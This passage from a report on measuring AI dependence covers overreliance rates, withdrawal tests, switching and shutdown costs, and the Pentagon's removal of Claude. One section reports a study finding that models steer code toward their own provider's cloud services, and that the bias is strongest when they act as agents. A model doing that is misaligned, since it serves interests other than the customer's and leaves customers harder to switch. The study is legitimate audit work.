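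*Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) calls this problem the stock–formation gap. Usage data record people applying skills they already have, but show little about whether anyone is learning new ones. A caseworker with twenty years' experience and a recruit who has never decided a claim by hand might both approve 250 drafts a month, and the supplier's logs would look the same. Experiments can measure whether skills are forming, but not at the scale of current AI use.

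Two people can submit equally good AI-assisted work to a programming site although only one of them is learning to program, and the site's logs may not show the difference. From 2018 to 2025, *When the Scaffold Stays On* (Yao, 2026) followed 10,419 users of Codeforces, a practice and contest site that enforces no restriction on AI. It then checked which of them reached two international contests that ban AI and supervise entrants in person. The results are consistent with the supervised contests admitting users who combined AI with their own practice and excluding those who used AI to replace it.

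Good work with AI is also an unreliable guide to what people can do without it. Wu, Belem and Fu (2026), in *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development*, gave people logic puzzles before, during and after a period in which they could ask an AI for help. Those who asked for help did worse once it ended, and predictions based on their assisted scores overestimated how well they would do alone. A director who judged her staff by the quality of their AI-assisted decisions would likewise overestimate how well they could decide without it.

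### Signs of reliance in conversations

An AI company can also examine what people say to its chatbot. *Who's in Charge?*, published in January 2026, analysed 1.5 million consumer conversations with Anthropic's Claude from 12 to 19 December 2025. The researchers looked for three ways a conversation could disempower users: distorting their picture of reality, replacing their value judgements, or taking over actions that ought to express their values. Transcripts rarely show what users truly value or what they do next, so the researchers mostly measured the *potential* for these harms. They also rated four conditions that might make the harms more likely, one of which was "reliance and dependency".

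Claude Haiku 4.5 first screened out conversations with little relevance, such as purely technical ones, and kept almost 90% of the conversations that contained a moderate or severe problem. Claude Opus 4.5 then rated the rest on four-level scales from "none" to "severe". More than 95% of its ratings fell within one level of a human's, which is a lenient standard because a "moderate" counts as close enough to a "severe".

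Severe cases were rare. Severe potential for distorting reality was the most common of the three, at 0.076% of conversations, though that would still be 76,000 a day for a chatbot with 100 million daily conversations. The other two each appeared in between one in 10,000 and one in 1,000 conversations. About one conversation in 300 involved a severely vulnerable user. Rates depended heavily on the subject. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential, compared with under 1% of those about software development.

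Some transcripts contained signs that the harm had occurred, for instance when a user regretted sending a message that Claude had written. Signs of distorted action appeared in 0.018% of conversations, and signs of distorted beliefs in 0.048%. The researchers treat these figures as lower bounds, since people who regret following advice may never come back to say so.

In a sample of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down between late 2024 and late 2025, the share with moderate or severe potential rose, particularly after May 2025, but stayed below 10%. Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4 at about that time, but the rise took several months, so the new models are unlikely to be the whole explanation. A shift towards riskier subjects does not fully explain the rise either, because the share also rose within those subjects.

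Different people may have been leaving ratings, or users may have grown more willing to confide in Claude. Better models might also have given people fewer routine failures to complain about, so personal conversations made up a larger share of what they rated. The data are not enough to tell these explanations apart.

Users gave conversations with moderate or severe potential a thumbs-up more often than average. Approval fell well below average when the transcript showed that the user had acted against their own values, often with regret. It stayed above average when the user had adopted a false belief, presumably because they didn't know it was false. Users therefore seem to give lower ratings for this kind of harm mainly when they notice it.

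The method would probably miss the benefits office, because its example of severe dependency is a user who writes "I can't get through my day without you", and a caseworker who approves drafts without comment gives no such sign. The researchers also count a lost skill as disempowering only if people needed it to see the world accurately or to judge and act by their own values.

### Accepting wrong outputs

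Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, treat overreliance as something people do, as distinct from trust, which is something they feel. That makes it possible to count:

$$\text{overreliance rate} = \frac{\text{wrong outputs accepted}}{\text{wrong outputs shown}}$$

Suppose in month 6 the benefits office shows its caseworkers 50 drafts it knows to be wrong, and they approve 30. The overreliance rate is 30/50, or 60%. With so few drafts, the true rate could plausibly be from about 46% to 72%, so a result of 65% the following month would be weak evidence that overreliance had risen. If the agent gets 2% of its 10,000 monthly drafts wrong and the caseworkers miss 60% of those errors too, 120 wrong decisions go out every month.

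A caseworker who rejected every draft would score a perfect 0% for overreliance but make the agent useless. The office should therefore also count how many correct drafts people reject.

The rate at which overseers accept wrong outputs is hard to measure in ordinary work, because nobody knows which outputs are wrong until someone checks them. A planted-error test mixes cases that overseers ought to reject into their normal work, so the testers already know which of those cases are wrong and can count how many the overseers accept.

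In the benefits office, an experienced official could alter the agent's drafts for real claims, so that one counts a claimant's income twice and another ignores a missing document. She would record the right decisions, put the altered drafts in the caseworkers' queues, and intercept any approved drafts before money went out. Her errors should resemble the agent's own, since people may catch a crude mistake and miss a plausible one. They should also be rare, because caseworkers who found an error in every third draft would start reading more carefully, and the test would no longer measure how they normally review drafts.

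A caseworker who approves a wrong draft may not have read it, or may have read it and missed the error. The official can find out which by later giving him a similar claim with no draft attached. If he decides it correctly, he probably still has the skill and needs more time or a better reason to check the drafts. If he can't, telling him to be more careful won't help.

Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, planted errors on a larger scale. Participants answered seven questions designed so that the obvious answer is wrong, and most of them could consult a chatbot. On randomly chosen questions, hidden instructions made the chatbot give the obvious wrong answer with a short, confident explanation. In the first of three studies, with 359 participants, people who consulted the chatbot followed 92.7% of its right answers and 79.8% of its wrong ones, a difference of only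 about 13 percentage points.

The 79.8% is a poor measure of the chatbot's effect on accuracy. Participants consulted the chatbot on only 52.8% of the questions where it would have misled them, so they accepted its wrong answer on about 42% of all such questions. Many of them would also have given the obvious wrong answer unaided. People with no chatbot got 45.8% of questions right and people with access to a faulty one got 31.5%, so the faulty chatbot lowered accuracy by about 14 points. An office running a planted-error test needs a similar comparison, with some caseworkers deciding the same claims without a draft.

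Access to the chatbot raised participants' average confidence from 65.3% to 77.0%, even though about half of its answers were wrong. Asking overseers whether they check carefully is therefore a poor substitute for testing them. In the second study, a 30-second limit made little difference to how often people followed wrong advice. In the third study, Shaw and Nave paid participants for correct answers and gave them feedback on each question, but faulty advice still lowered accuracy.

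These participants were solving puzzles and had no duty to check anyone's work. They also saw far more errors than users of a commercially successful agent would. Professional overseers might do better because they know the subject, or worse because they see errors so rarely that they stop checking.

The formula doesn't work for every question. Ibrahim and colleagues point out that life choices, creative decisions and ethical judgements often have no clear standard of correctness, and that a chatbot's answer can be partly right. If a user asks whether to leave her husband, a monitor can't count the reply in the numerator or the denominator. Ibrahim and colleagues also used three language models to label 1,339 reports in the AI Incident Database, and counted those that involved overreliance. The count rose as AI spread, but it lags behind the harm, which somebody must first notice and report.

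### Taking the system away

A withdrawal test removes the AI system for a time and measures how well people perform without it. Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, ran three such experiments with 1,222 online participants. In the first, people worked through 12 fraction problems, and a randomly chosen group had GPT-5 in a sidebar. The model already had every problem and its solution, so a participant could type "answer?" and copy the result. The researchers then removed the sidebar without warning, and everyone had three more problems to do alone. Participants could skip any problem, and since wrong answers carried no penalty, the researchers took skipping as a sign of giving up.

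| Experiment | People analysed | Solved unaided, AI group and control group | Skipped, AI group and control group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions | 305 | 57% and 74% | 20% and 11% |
| Fractions, with a pretest | 585 | 71% and 77% | 10% and 7% (not significant) |
| Reading comprehension | 168 | 76% and 89% | 8% and 1% |

The first result probably exaggerates the harm. The researchers excluded anyone who solved fewer than three of the 12 practice problems, but weak participants in the AI group could reach three by copying from the AI. Exclusions removed 43 of the 163 people in the control group but only 6 of the 191 in the AI group. In the second experiment, the researchers screened people with an unaided pretest instead. The gap in accuracy shrank from 17 points to 6, and the difference in skipping was no longer statistically significant. Both effects appeared again in the third experiment,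 which had a smaller sample. Overall, the evidence that AI lowers later accuracy is stronger than the evidence that it makes people give up.

The gap more likely comes from a difference in practice than from people forgetting how fractions work, since the sessions lasted only about 10 to 15 minutes. The control group had just practised on every problem, while many people in the AI group had not. Liu and colleagues also suggest that people who get answers in seconds come to find unaided work more of an effort. They tested participants immediately, so the experiments can't show whether the gap would last until the next day or grow with daily use. However, Liu and colleagues cite a trial by Barcaui that found lasting declines among undergraduates after AI-assisted coursework.

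*How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) reports a trial at Anthropic on learning at work. In it, 52 programmers had up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks with Trio, a code library none of them had used. Half could ask an AI assistant that could write the whole solution. Everyone then took a quiz without AI. The AI group scored 4.15 points lower out of 27, about 15% of the marks (the paper gives 17%), and was not significantly faster on average.

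The widest gap was on questions about finding errors in code, probably because the control group had run into more errors and had to fix them. Anthropic notes in its summary of the trial that people will still need the skills to catch errors and oversee AI in high-stakes settings.

The benefits office has to worry about recruits who never learn a skill, like a programmer who never learns Trio, and about experienced staff who lose skills they once had. The best-known evidence on experienced professionals comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied endoscopists at several centres after they had been exposed to AI. Shaw and Nave cite the study as evidence that repeatedly deferring to an AI can erode doctors' unaided diagnostic performance.

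The colonoscopy study was observational, and Liu and colleagues place it among the largely correlational evidence. It did not randomly assign doctors to work with or without AI, so a fall in detection rates after a hospital introduces AI could be due to lost skill, a heavier workload, different patients, or a change in which examinations doctors do unaided. Still, the study concerns trained people doing their real job, which makes it more comparable to the benefits office than any experiment with fractions is.

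### When people refuse to work without AI

METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, had trouble finding developers willing to work without AI on some tasks. Its first study, using data from early 2025, found that AI tools made experienced open-source developers take 19% longer to complete tasks. It began a second study in August 2025 with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks, randomly allowing or forbidding AI on each task. METR (2026) reported in February that the new data gave an unreliable signal, mainly because more developers were declining to take part.

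An increasing share of participants in METR's study said they would not want to do half their work without AI, even for $50 an hour on tasks they chose themselves. Between 30% and 50% of those surveyed said they had kept some tasks out of the study because they feared having to do them without AI. One participant completed none of the tasks on which METR had forbidden AI. Another compared working without AI to walking across a city after getting used to taking an Uber.

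METR measured unwillingness and did not test whether anyone had become a worse programmer. It thinks developers were unwilling mainly because they now expect AI to save them a lot of time. Lower pay probably contributed, since the first study had offered $150 an hour. The original slowdown did not reappear. Among the ten developers who returned, METR estimates that AI cut the time per task by 18%, with a plausible range from a 38% cut to a 9% increase. The estimate for new recruits was a 4% cut. METR believes the true benefit is probably larger, because the developers and tasks that would benefit most from AI were missing.

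A withdrawal test in an office could go wrong in the same way if the caseworkers most attached to the agent refuse to take part, because those who remain may make the office look more independent than it is. Shen and Tamkin had a related problem in their early pilots, where 35% of the people told to work without AI used it anyway, and about 25% still did after a stricter warning. They moved to another recruitment platform and checked screen recordings. The director should count refusals and cheating among her results, and make sure that caseworkers can't use the agent or a substitute on their phones.

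### Asking for answers or for explanations

The withdrawal studies don't show that every use of AI weakens people. In Liu and colleagues' second experiment, the 61% of the AI group who said they had mainly asked for answers solved 65% of the final problems. The 27% who had asked for hints or clarification solved 76%, close to the control group's 77%. The 12% who said they hadn't used the AI solved 89%.

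That last figure calls for caution, because ignoring a sidebar can't make anyone better at fractions than a control group that never had it. The people who ignored it were probably more able or more motivated from the start. Such differences may also explain some of the gap between the hint and answer groups, although the groups' pretest scores did not differ significantly.

Shen and Tamkin's recordings suggest a similar pattern. Programmers who asked the assistant only conceptual questions averaged 65% on the quiz, while those who had it write all their code averaged 39%. Another group, who repeatedly asked it to find or fix their errors, averaged 24% and were the slowest. These groups were small, with seven, four and four people respectively.

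Randomising the kind of help people get would give more convincing evidence than letting them choose it. Liu and colleagues describe one such trial, by Bastani and colleagues, in which GPT-4 help during maths practice worsened high-school students' later unaided work. A version designed to tutor students reduced the harm but did not remove it. Wu and colleagues randomised how much participants had to give up to ask for help, and found that they asked more often when they had to give up less. Participants who put more independent effort into the puzzles gained more skill, but the researchers did not randomise that effort.

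*To Boldly Go Where No One Has Gone Before* (Choudhuri, 2026) reports more favourable results from a survey of 331 Microsoft developers about what AI lets them do that they couldn't do before. Of these, 36.9% described work that had been beyond their reach, and developers reported learning new skills with AI. Self-reports can't establish what they could now do without AI, and Shaw and Nave's participants grew more confident even with a chatbot that was often wrong. But a withdrawal test could also miss this benefit, because it measures performance on the old task and not on the new work that AI made possible.

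### Early warnings and late records

An early warning measure has to change while there is still time to act. Delegation to AI changes early enough, but it also rises when a tool is good, so the director can use it mainly to decide where to test. A rise in refusals to work without AI is ambiguous for the same reason, though it would be a sign that withdrawal tests are about to become harder to run.

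How people work with the agent may be more informative. The office could record how often a caseworker writes down his own decision before opening the agent's draft. If that fell from 80% of claims to 20%, he would be getting much less practice, perhaps long before his skill noticeably declined. Wu and colleagues' finding about independent effort supports this measure, although it comes from logic puzzles.

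The overreliance rate is another promising early warning of lost skill. A caseworker may stop checking drafts while he still knows how to check them, and at that stage the remedy can be as simple as a lighter caseload. It is plausible but unproven that careless approval comes before lost skill, since none of these experiments followed the same workers for long enough to find out.

A withdrawal test detects a caseworker's loss of skill only after it has happened, but it can still warn the office in time if enough colleagues pass to retrain those who fail. In month 3, about 35 of the 40 caseworkers can decide claims unaided. If the director tests ten of them at random, there is a 22% chance that all ten pass and she misses the problem. Testing all 40 would identify the five who can't. By month 24, even a small sample would almost certainly reveal the problem, but only five caseworkers would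 be left to retrain the other 35.

Recruits' results need to be reported separately, because experienced staff can keep the average respectable for years even if no recruits learn the job. The director could compare recruits' unaided decisions after six months with those of people who had joined before the agent arrived, but she would need records from before then. If she first tested staff in month 12, she would find 20 capable caseworkers and could not know that there had once been 40.

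## Measuring switching costs: replacing a supplier and doing without AI

Suppose the director tests her staff in month 12, finds that 20 of them can still decide claims unaided, and wants to know what it would cost to get rid of the agent. The switching cost is the cost of moving to a rival agent, and the shutdown cost is the cost of going back to people. People often call both of these lock-in, but the switching cost can fall while the shutdown cost rises. A monitor who tracked only the switching cost would then report that the office was becoming less locked in.

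### The two costs in the benefits office

One way to compare the two costs is to count the claims that the office would fail to decide. In month 12, the 20 capable caseworkers can decide 5,000 of the 10,000 claims that arrive each month. Suppose the office can train five new caseworkers a month, who add 1,250 claims to its monthly capacity. If the director switches the agent off, the office falls behind by 5,000 claims in the first month and by less in each month after that, until it has 40 caseworkers again:

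$$5{,}000 + 3{,}750 + 2{,}500 + 1{,}250 = 12{,}500$$

In month 24, only five caseworkers can decide claims. The shortfall starts at 8,750 claims, takes seven months to disappear, and totals 35,000 claims. The first month's shortfall is 1.75 times what it would have been a year earlier, but the total is 2.8 times as large, because a bigger gap also takes longer to close. If the office falls behind for $k$ months, the backlog is $1{,}250 \times k(k+1)/2$, so it grows roughly with the square of the time needed to retrain.

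Forty caseworkers can keep up with new claims but would need to work overtime to reduce the backlog. With 10% overtime they would clear 1,000 old claims a month, so a backlog of 12,500 would take about a year and one of 35,000 nearly three. These estimates are probably optimistic, because somebody has to train the recruits, and in month 24 the only people who can are the same five who are deciding all the claims.

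Now suppose the director stops the agent in month 24 and a rival agent is ready after one month. The office falls 8,750 claims behind, a quarter of the backlog from a shutdown. If installing a rival would have taken three months a year earlier, perhaps because suppliers had not yet agreed on common file formats, the two costs have moved in opposite directions:

| | Month 12 | Month 24 |
|---|---|---|
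| Caseworkers who can decide claims unaided | 20 | 5 |
| Time to install a rival agent | 3 months | 1 month |
| Backlog from switching supplier | 11,250 | 8,750 |
| Backlog from doing without AI | 12,500 | 35,000 |

These switching figures assume that the old agent stops on the day the director decides to replace it. If it can keep running until the rival is ready, the office can avoid a backlog. A contract requiring the supplier to continue service during a handover could therefore help the office more than a faster rival would. The contract would not help if the supplier went bankrupt or if the agent were too dangerous to leave running.

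Whether a switching cost amounts to entrenchment depends on how much disruption the office can tolerate. Suppose the government would accept a backlog of at most 20,000 claims, or two months' worth. In month 16, when 15 capable caseworkers remain, a shutdown would produce a backlog of 18,750. By month 20, with ten left, it would produce one of 26,250. Between those months the director loses the practical ability to do without AI, although her contract and legal powers have not changed. She can still replace the supplier, just as the courier firm could replace its navigation app.

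### What a customer has to rebuild

The time needed to install a rival is hard to guess from the model alone. Taboga (2026), in *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1*, lists what customers of AI companies would have to leave behind or redo: conversation histories, agents connected to their other software, passwords and access rules for those connections, and prompts and tests tuned to one model's behavior.

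Some of these are becoming easier to move. *Token Economics for LLM Agents* (2026) notes that the Model Context Protocol, a shared standard for connecting models to tools and data, lowers switching costs. But a service that stores a customer's working memory raises them. Switching can therefore become harder even as the price of using a model falls, so a monitor can't infer from lower prices that customers are freer to leave.

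*When Digitalization Transforms Itself* (2026) describes another kind of dependence, which it calls software production lock-in. A company can already depend on a particular program or on the cloud provider that runs it. Once AI agents write its software, it may also depend on one model to make new programs, because its instructions, tests and staff skills are all tailored to that model. The paper proposes this as a concept and does not measure how often it happens.

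### The Pentagon's removal of Claude

The US Department of Defense's removal of Claude, Anthropic's model, in 2026 is the most complete real case of an organisation replacing an AI supplier under pressure. Claude had been the first frontier model on the department's classified networks. The department wanted to use it for all lawful purposes, but Anthropic refused to allow mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. On 27 February, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the department six months to phase Claude out. He also designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label normally applied to firms with ties to foreign adversaries.

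Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?* put the time needed to replace the model itself at a matter of minutes, citing a source close to Palantir, the company that hosted Claude on the military's networks. Everything around the model would take longer to change, including security approvals and users' habits. Lauren Kahn, a researcher at Georgetown University and former Pentagon official, expected users to keep checking for Claude's familiar mistakes while its replacement made different ones.

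Military staff and contractors described the practical difficulties in a Reuters report that Air Force Times carried in March. Joe Saunders, who runs the contractor RunSafe Security, said certifying a replacement system could take 12 to 18 months. Palantir would have to rebuild parts of Maven Smart System, its platform for analysing intelligence and selecting targets, because they included workflows built with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool. Developers risked losing agents they had made to search large amounts of data. People went back to using Microsoft Excel for some work that Claude had done, such as querying large datasets.

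Some people also delayed on purpose. A Pentagon technologist said staff were "slow-rolling" the replacement because they were still using Claude to create workflows. A federal agency's chief information officer planned to go slowly, hoping the government and Anthropic would settle before the deadline. Officials had to decide whether to commit fully to another supplier or to remove Claude in a way that let them restore it quickly.

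The department staggered the start of the changeover. In mid-March its chief AI officer, Cameron Stanley, said it would take more than a month to begin replacing the Anthropic products in use in operations in Iran, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says* (2026). Financial Express' *Anthropic can still be used by Trump’s Pentagon* reports that an internal memo let a unit apply to keep Claude beyond the deadline for a mission-critical activity with "no viable alternative", if it submitted a plan for managing the risk. The memo prioritized removing Claude from the most sensitive systems, such as those for nuclear weapons. Contractors had 180 days to certify that they had complied, and a lawyer who advises them expected many requests for waivers.

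Smaller firms began switching sooner and may have moved faster. Capital Brief's *Defence tech companies drop Claude after Pentagon blacklists Anthropic* reports that within days of the ban, ten start-ups backed by one investor had cut back their use of Claude for defence work and were replacing it. They had a strong reason to hurry because most of that investor's companies were involved in large defence contracts.

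The six months ended in late August with the work unfinished. On 10 September Emil Michael, the department's technology chief, told reporters that "about 90%" had moved and that the rest would follow by the end of the month. Vincent (2026), in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, reports his remarks as being about classified systems. It isn't clear whether the 90% was a share of systems, users or tasks. If the easiest cases moved first, the last 10% could have required a large share of the effort.

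On 5 October the department told the BBC that it "has ceased the use of Anthropic products". It gave the same statement to MeriTalk, a trade publication on government technology. But when Michael was asked on television in November whether the Pentagon used Claude at all, he replied, "Not for sort of war activities", according to Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). He also said it was not used for supply-chain work or for the uses that Anthropic refuses to allow, but he did not rule out that some other use had continued.

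Accounts also differ on when Maven stopped using Claude. Michael said in September that all the Maven and Palantir work had moved "months ago". The BBC's report, reprinted by MyJoyOnline as *Pentagon stops using Anthropic AI tools after blacklisting company, BBC told*, cites several people who said Claude was still being used for intelligence gathering and operations against Iran the week before the October statement. Several sources told the BBC that such work ran partly through Maven, though the report doesn't date Claude's last use there. Kahn took the late finish as a sign of how deeply Claude had been built into the system. Both accounts could be partly true if Palantir had moved its main workflows while some users kept access to Claude. But Michael had a reason to make the change sound easy, and most of the BBC's sources were anonymous, so the date remains uncertain.

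### How much the Pentagon case can show

A little over seven months passed between Hegseth's order and the department's statement, longer than the deadline but shorter than the 12 to 18 months Saunders estimated for certification. His estimate was for a whole new system, so it may not have applied to putting a different model inside an existing one. The exemptions and the urgency of the order may also have shortened the process. Either way, an organisation that relied on contractors' estimates of its switching cost could have been wrong by a factor of two.

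The seven months include time people spent hoping for a political settlement, and the department was fighting a war from the day after the order, so the figure isn't a clean measure of technical difficulty either. To find out what slowed a replacement, a monitor has to separate such causes, because a firmer order can overcome reluctance but won't speed up a security review.

The obstacles in these reports came from certification rules, work that people had built on the model, and users who liked it, not from anything Claude did to stay in place. The model also did not become entrenched in the full sense, since the people entitled to remove it did so, at least for military operations. They could do so partly because other suppliers were available. Google, OpenAI and xAI all signed contracts with the department, and Michael said some Maven users preferred the newer versions of ChatGPT.

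The case provides almost no evidence about doing without AI. The closest is the return to Excel, but nobody has published how much longer those tasks took. One official told Vincent that 20 minutes with Claude at home could equal four hours on government systems. This is one person's impression, and it compares a well-equipped AI tool with a limited one, because the official couldn't build agents or connect an inbox on the government's platform.

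The Pentagon may have made its AI suppliers easier to replace while making it harder to work without AI. Michael said it had been a mistake to rely on a single model, whichever company made it, and the department now uses several, which should make the next replacement easier. But another official told Vincent about refusing to look at any work that the team had not run through AI at least once. If many managers gave orders like that, fewer people would practise working without AI, however many suppliers the department had.

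Leaving a supplier also doesn't have to be permanent. Anthropic reports that weekly users of its government product increased about eightfold after February and that around 500 federal, state and local organisations use Claude, though nobody has independently checked these figures. Business Today's *Despite Pentagon blacklist, Anthropic expands US government AI deal* describes a new agreement in October that offers discounts to civilian agencies and other levels of government. The Pentagon would probably find it easier to return if the dispute ended, because so many other public bodies use Claude.

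### Models that choose their own provider's services

Palantir's trouble with Maven came partly from workflows built with the model it had to remove. A model that writes software also makes choices that remain after the model is replaced, such as which company's database the software will use. Many AI companies sell such services or have close ties to a company that does.

Catal, Wolf and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Favor Their Providers?*, tested whether models with ties to a provider choose its services more often than other models do. They used 20 programming scenarios, such as storing files or translating text, for which several large providers offer comparable services. Ten of the 13 models had ties to Google, OpenAI, Amazon, IBM or Alibaba. The other three, from DeepSeek, Mistral and xAI, served as controls because they had no known tie to any provider in the test.

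The controls are necessary because a service may simply be popular. On one messaging task, every model chose Google's service except Amazon's models, which chose Amazon's. If Catal and colleagues had only counted how often Google's models chose Google, they would have mistaken a common preference for a bias. They therefore measured bias as the rate at which a model chose its own provider minus the rate at which the controls chose that provider. If a Google model chose Google for 50 tasks in 100 and the controls did so for 35, the model's bias would be 15 percentage points.

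Across 15,600 single answers, six of the ten models with ties showed a statistically significant bias towards their own provider. The researchers then had models work as agents, each building a small project of ten files. The bias grew in most of them, and all seven of the models with ties that they tested this way favoured their own provider. These were the three largest effects, in percentage points:

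| Model | Provider | Bias in single answers | Bias as an agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Google | 18.8 | 39.2 |
| Nova Pro | Amazon | 12.2 | 30.8 |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | OpenAI and Microsoft | 7.9 | 18.2 |

Telling an agent about the alternatives did not reliably reduce its bias. When the instructions listed comparable services from other providers, Nova Pro's bias fell from 51.0 points to 10.6, but Gemini 2.5 Pro's rose from 13.1 to 19.6.

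Models also tended to keep using the provider they chose for a project's first file. Four of the ten files in each project did jobs that had no technical need for the same provider as the first. When Gemini 2.5 Flash chose Google for the first file, Google accounted for 90.3% of the choices in those later files. Some of that must reflect the model's general preference for Google, which it chose for 75.6% of first files. Alibaba's Qwen 3.6 Plus provides stronger evidence because it chose Alibaba for only 4.5% of first files, but when it did, Alibaba's share of the later files was 77.8%. However, that figure is based on only about nine of the model's 200 projects.

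Catal and colleagues warn that their results are not evidence of intent. A model might favour its provider because its training included more of that provider's documentation, and they leave the cause to later research. Whatever the cause, the effect on the customer is much the same. Suppose the benefits office has its agent write a program that sends letters to claimants, and the agent picks its own provider's storage and translation services. If the office changes supplier a year later, it must rewrite those parts or keep paying the old one, even if nobody, including the model, planned this. An auditor could detect the bias by counting how often each company's services appear in new code and comparing the result with code from an unaffiliated model.

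The study did not measure the cost of leaving a provider. It covers only Python programs, and its models are no longer the newest. The bias could be harmless where the provider's service is as good as the alternatives and easy to replace.

### The case that agents make migration cheap

Some economists expect the cost of leaving a provider to fall sharply. Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, argue that customers have mostly stayed with payroll systems, banks and business databases because leaving is a hassle. They would have to move records, update recurring payments, check that the new system meets the rules, and notify everyone affected. This work is laborious, but the results are easy to check. An AI agent could therefore match the old data fields to the new ones, test the connections and run both systems side by side until the new one is reliable. As agents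 get cheaper, the cost of this work approaches zero.

If they are right, agents could also cheaply undo much of the provider bias that Catal and colleagues found. For example, an agent from another supplier could rewrite the benefits office's letter program in an afternoon. *The Headless Firm* (2026) goes further, claiming that firms using agents can change providers instantly because they have invested almost nothing in any particular agent.

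The Pentagon's experience is hard to reconcile with "instantly", but it fits quite well with the more careful version of the argument, in which Catalini and colleagues say that some sources of lock-in will survive. A customer may be unable to export the history that makes a service useful, or may depend on other people who refuse to move. In regulated work, a mistake can be so serious that the customer hesitates to leave a system already known to comply. They give the example of a payroll provider, where moving the data becomes easy but responsibility for tax filings and errors is still a reason to stay. Security certification, which worried the Pentagon's contractors, is a similar obstacle. An agent can prepare the documents quickly, but the people who approve a system for classified use still have to be satisfied.

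There is also evidence that companies switch suppliers when the savings are large enough. Taboga cites a start-up called Lindy, which reportedly moved all its traffic from Claude to the Chinese model DeepSeek and saved several million dollars. He also estimates usage on OpenRouter, a marketplace through which developers can send requests to many models. Closed models (those whose weights are not public) from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI had 64% of usage in one week of January 2025 and 62% a year later, but their share had dropped to 23% by July 2026.

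That fall is weaker evidence of customers leaving than it seems. Total usage on the marketplace grew so fast that the four companies' traffic increased nearly fortyfold over the same 18 months. Much of the change could have come from new work going to other models while existing work stayed where it was. OpenRouter is also designed to make switching easy, so its users are probably among the least locked in.

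Taboga thinks switching costs still matter. He cites an earlier study that found closed models handled about 80% of OpenRouter's traffic between May and September 2025, even though open models reached about 90% of their performance at a much lower price. He takes this as a sign that customers pay to avoid the trouble of switching, among other things. They might also have been paying for the last 10% of performance, which can be worth a lot on difficult tasks.

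A substitute can also run out of capacity. After the Chinese company Moonshot AI released its Kimi K3 model in July 2026, demand was so high that the company temporarily stopped taking new subscriptions. The benefits office might be able to replace its supplier within a month under normal conditions, but not if the supplier had failed and its 1,000 other customers were looking for a replacement too.

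Even if Catalini and colleagues are right about switching, their argument gives no reason to think that shutting AI down would be easy. They expect automating junior work to cut off the supply of future experts, because people become experts by doing that work. An office could then be able to move between ten agents in an afternoon but have nobody left who could decide a claim. If it needed an agent to carry out each move, its ease of switching would also depend on having AI.

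### Indicators an organisation can use

The time it takes to replace a supplier is the most direct indicator of switching costs, provided the organisation decides in advance when to start and stop timing. Timing could start on the day the director orders the change and stop when the new agent has handled a full month's claims with no more errors than the old one. Otherwise, two officials can honestly give different dates, as may have happened with Maven. The director should also time each stage separately. If installing the model takes a day and security approval takes five months, a model that installs faster won't help her much, but getting a second supplier approved beforehand would.

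She can learn some of this without leaving her current supplier. The office could give a rival agent 500 old claims, with personal details removed, and record how long it took to connect the agent and bring its decisions up to standard. This trial would leave out the cost of retraining staff. To include it, the office would need to have some caseworkers check the rival's drafts, then count how many of its unfamiliar errors they missed.

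A second useful figure is the share of workflows with a tested fallback, meaning another method that has recently handled the real work. An untested plan, like the manual for deciding claims by hand that the benefits office has had all along, shouldn't count. The director needs separate figures for falling back on another AI system and on people. Suppose the office has 20 workflows and in the past year has run 16 of them on a second agent and three by hand. The shares are then 80% and 15%, and a report that gave only the 80% would hide most of the difficulty of doing without AI. It also matters which workflows have a tested fallback. If the three that people can still do by hand cover only address changes and other simple requests, the office could decide very few claims without AI.

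Requests for exemptions can supplement this figure. Under the Pentagon's memo, a unit that applied to keep Claude had to claim it had no viable alternative, so each application identified a workflow that might have no fallback. Some units would presumably have applied just because they preferred Claude. A reviewer could test a unit's claim by asking what it did when Claude was unavailable.

Outages provide that test without anyone having to order it. They also include people who would refuse to take part in a planned withdrawal, and such refusals spoiled METR's second study of programmers. The benefits office normally decides about 500 claims each working day. If the agent failed for a day and nobody had a substitute, the office should decide about 250 claims that day in month 12 and about 60 in month 24. The director should record what caseworkers did as well as how many claims they finished.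 Switching to a rival chatbot shows that the agent is easy to replace, and deciding claims by hand shows that caseworkers can do without AI, but waiting for the service to return shows neither.

A short outage usually makes dependence look milder than it is, because staff can put off the hard claims and catch up later in the week. It also can't show how long the office would need to rebuild its capacity, and that rebuilding time is why the backlog from a shutdown grew so much faster than the first month's shortfall. To measure it, the director would have to train five recruits to decide claims without the agent and time how long that takes.

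## Measuring concentration: how many functions and decisions rest on one system

If a thousand offices used the same agent and it failed, they would compete for the same retired caseworkers and the same few rival suppliers. The time one office needs to train five recruits is therefore a poor guide to what would happen if they all had to do it at once. A regulator responsible for all of them needs to know how much of their work depends on a single system.

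Suppliers are concentrated when a few companies have most of the customers. Functions are concentrated when many tasks stop or go wrong together because they depend on one system, and decisions are concentrated when only a few people or systems can settle an outcome. One kind of concentration can occur without another. For example, a ministry could buy everything from one supplier that runs each service on separate equipment, so a breakdown would stop only one service. It could also use ten suppliers and still let one AI system make the final decision on every budget.

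### Market shares

Economists often measure supplier concentration with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, which is the sum of the squared market shares in per cent. If three suppliers have shares of 50%, 30% and 20%, the index is

$$50^2 + 30^2 + 20^2 = 2{,}500 + 900 + 400 = 3{,}800$$

The index is 10,000, its maximum, when one supplier has the whole market, and near zero when many tiny suppliers share it. Dividing 10,000 by the index gives the number of equal-sized suppliers that would produce the same concentration, which is about 2.6 here.

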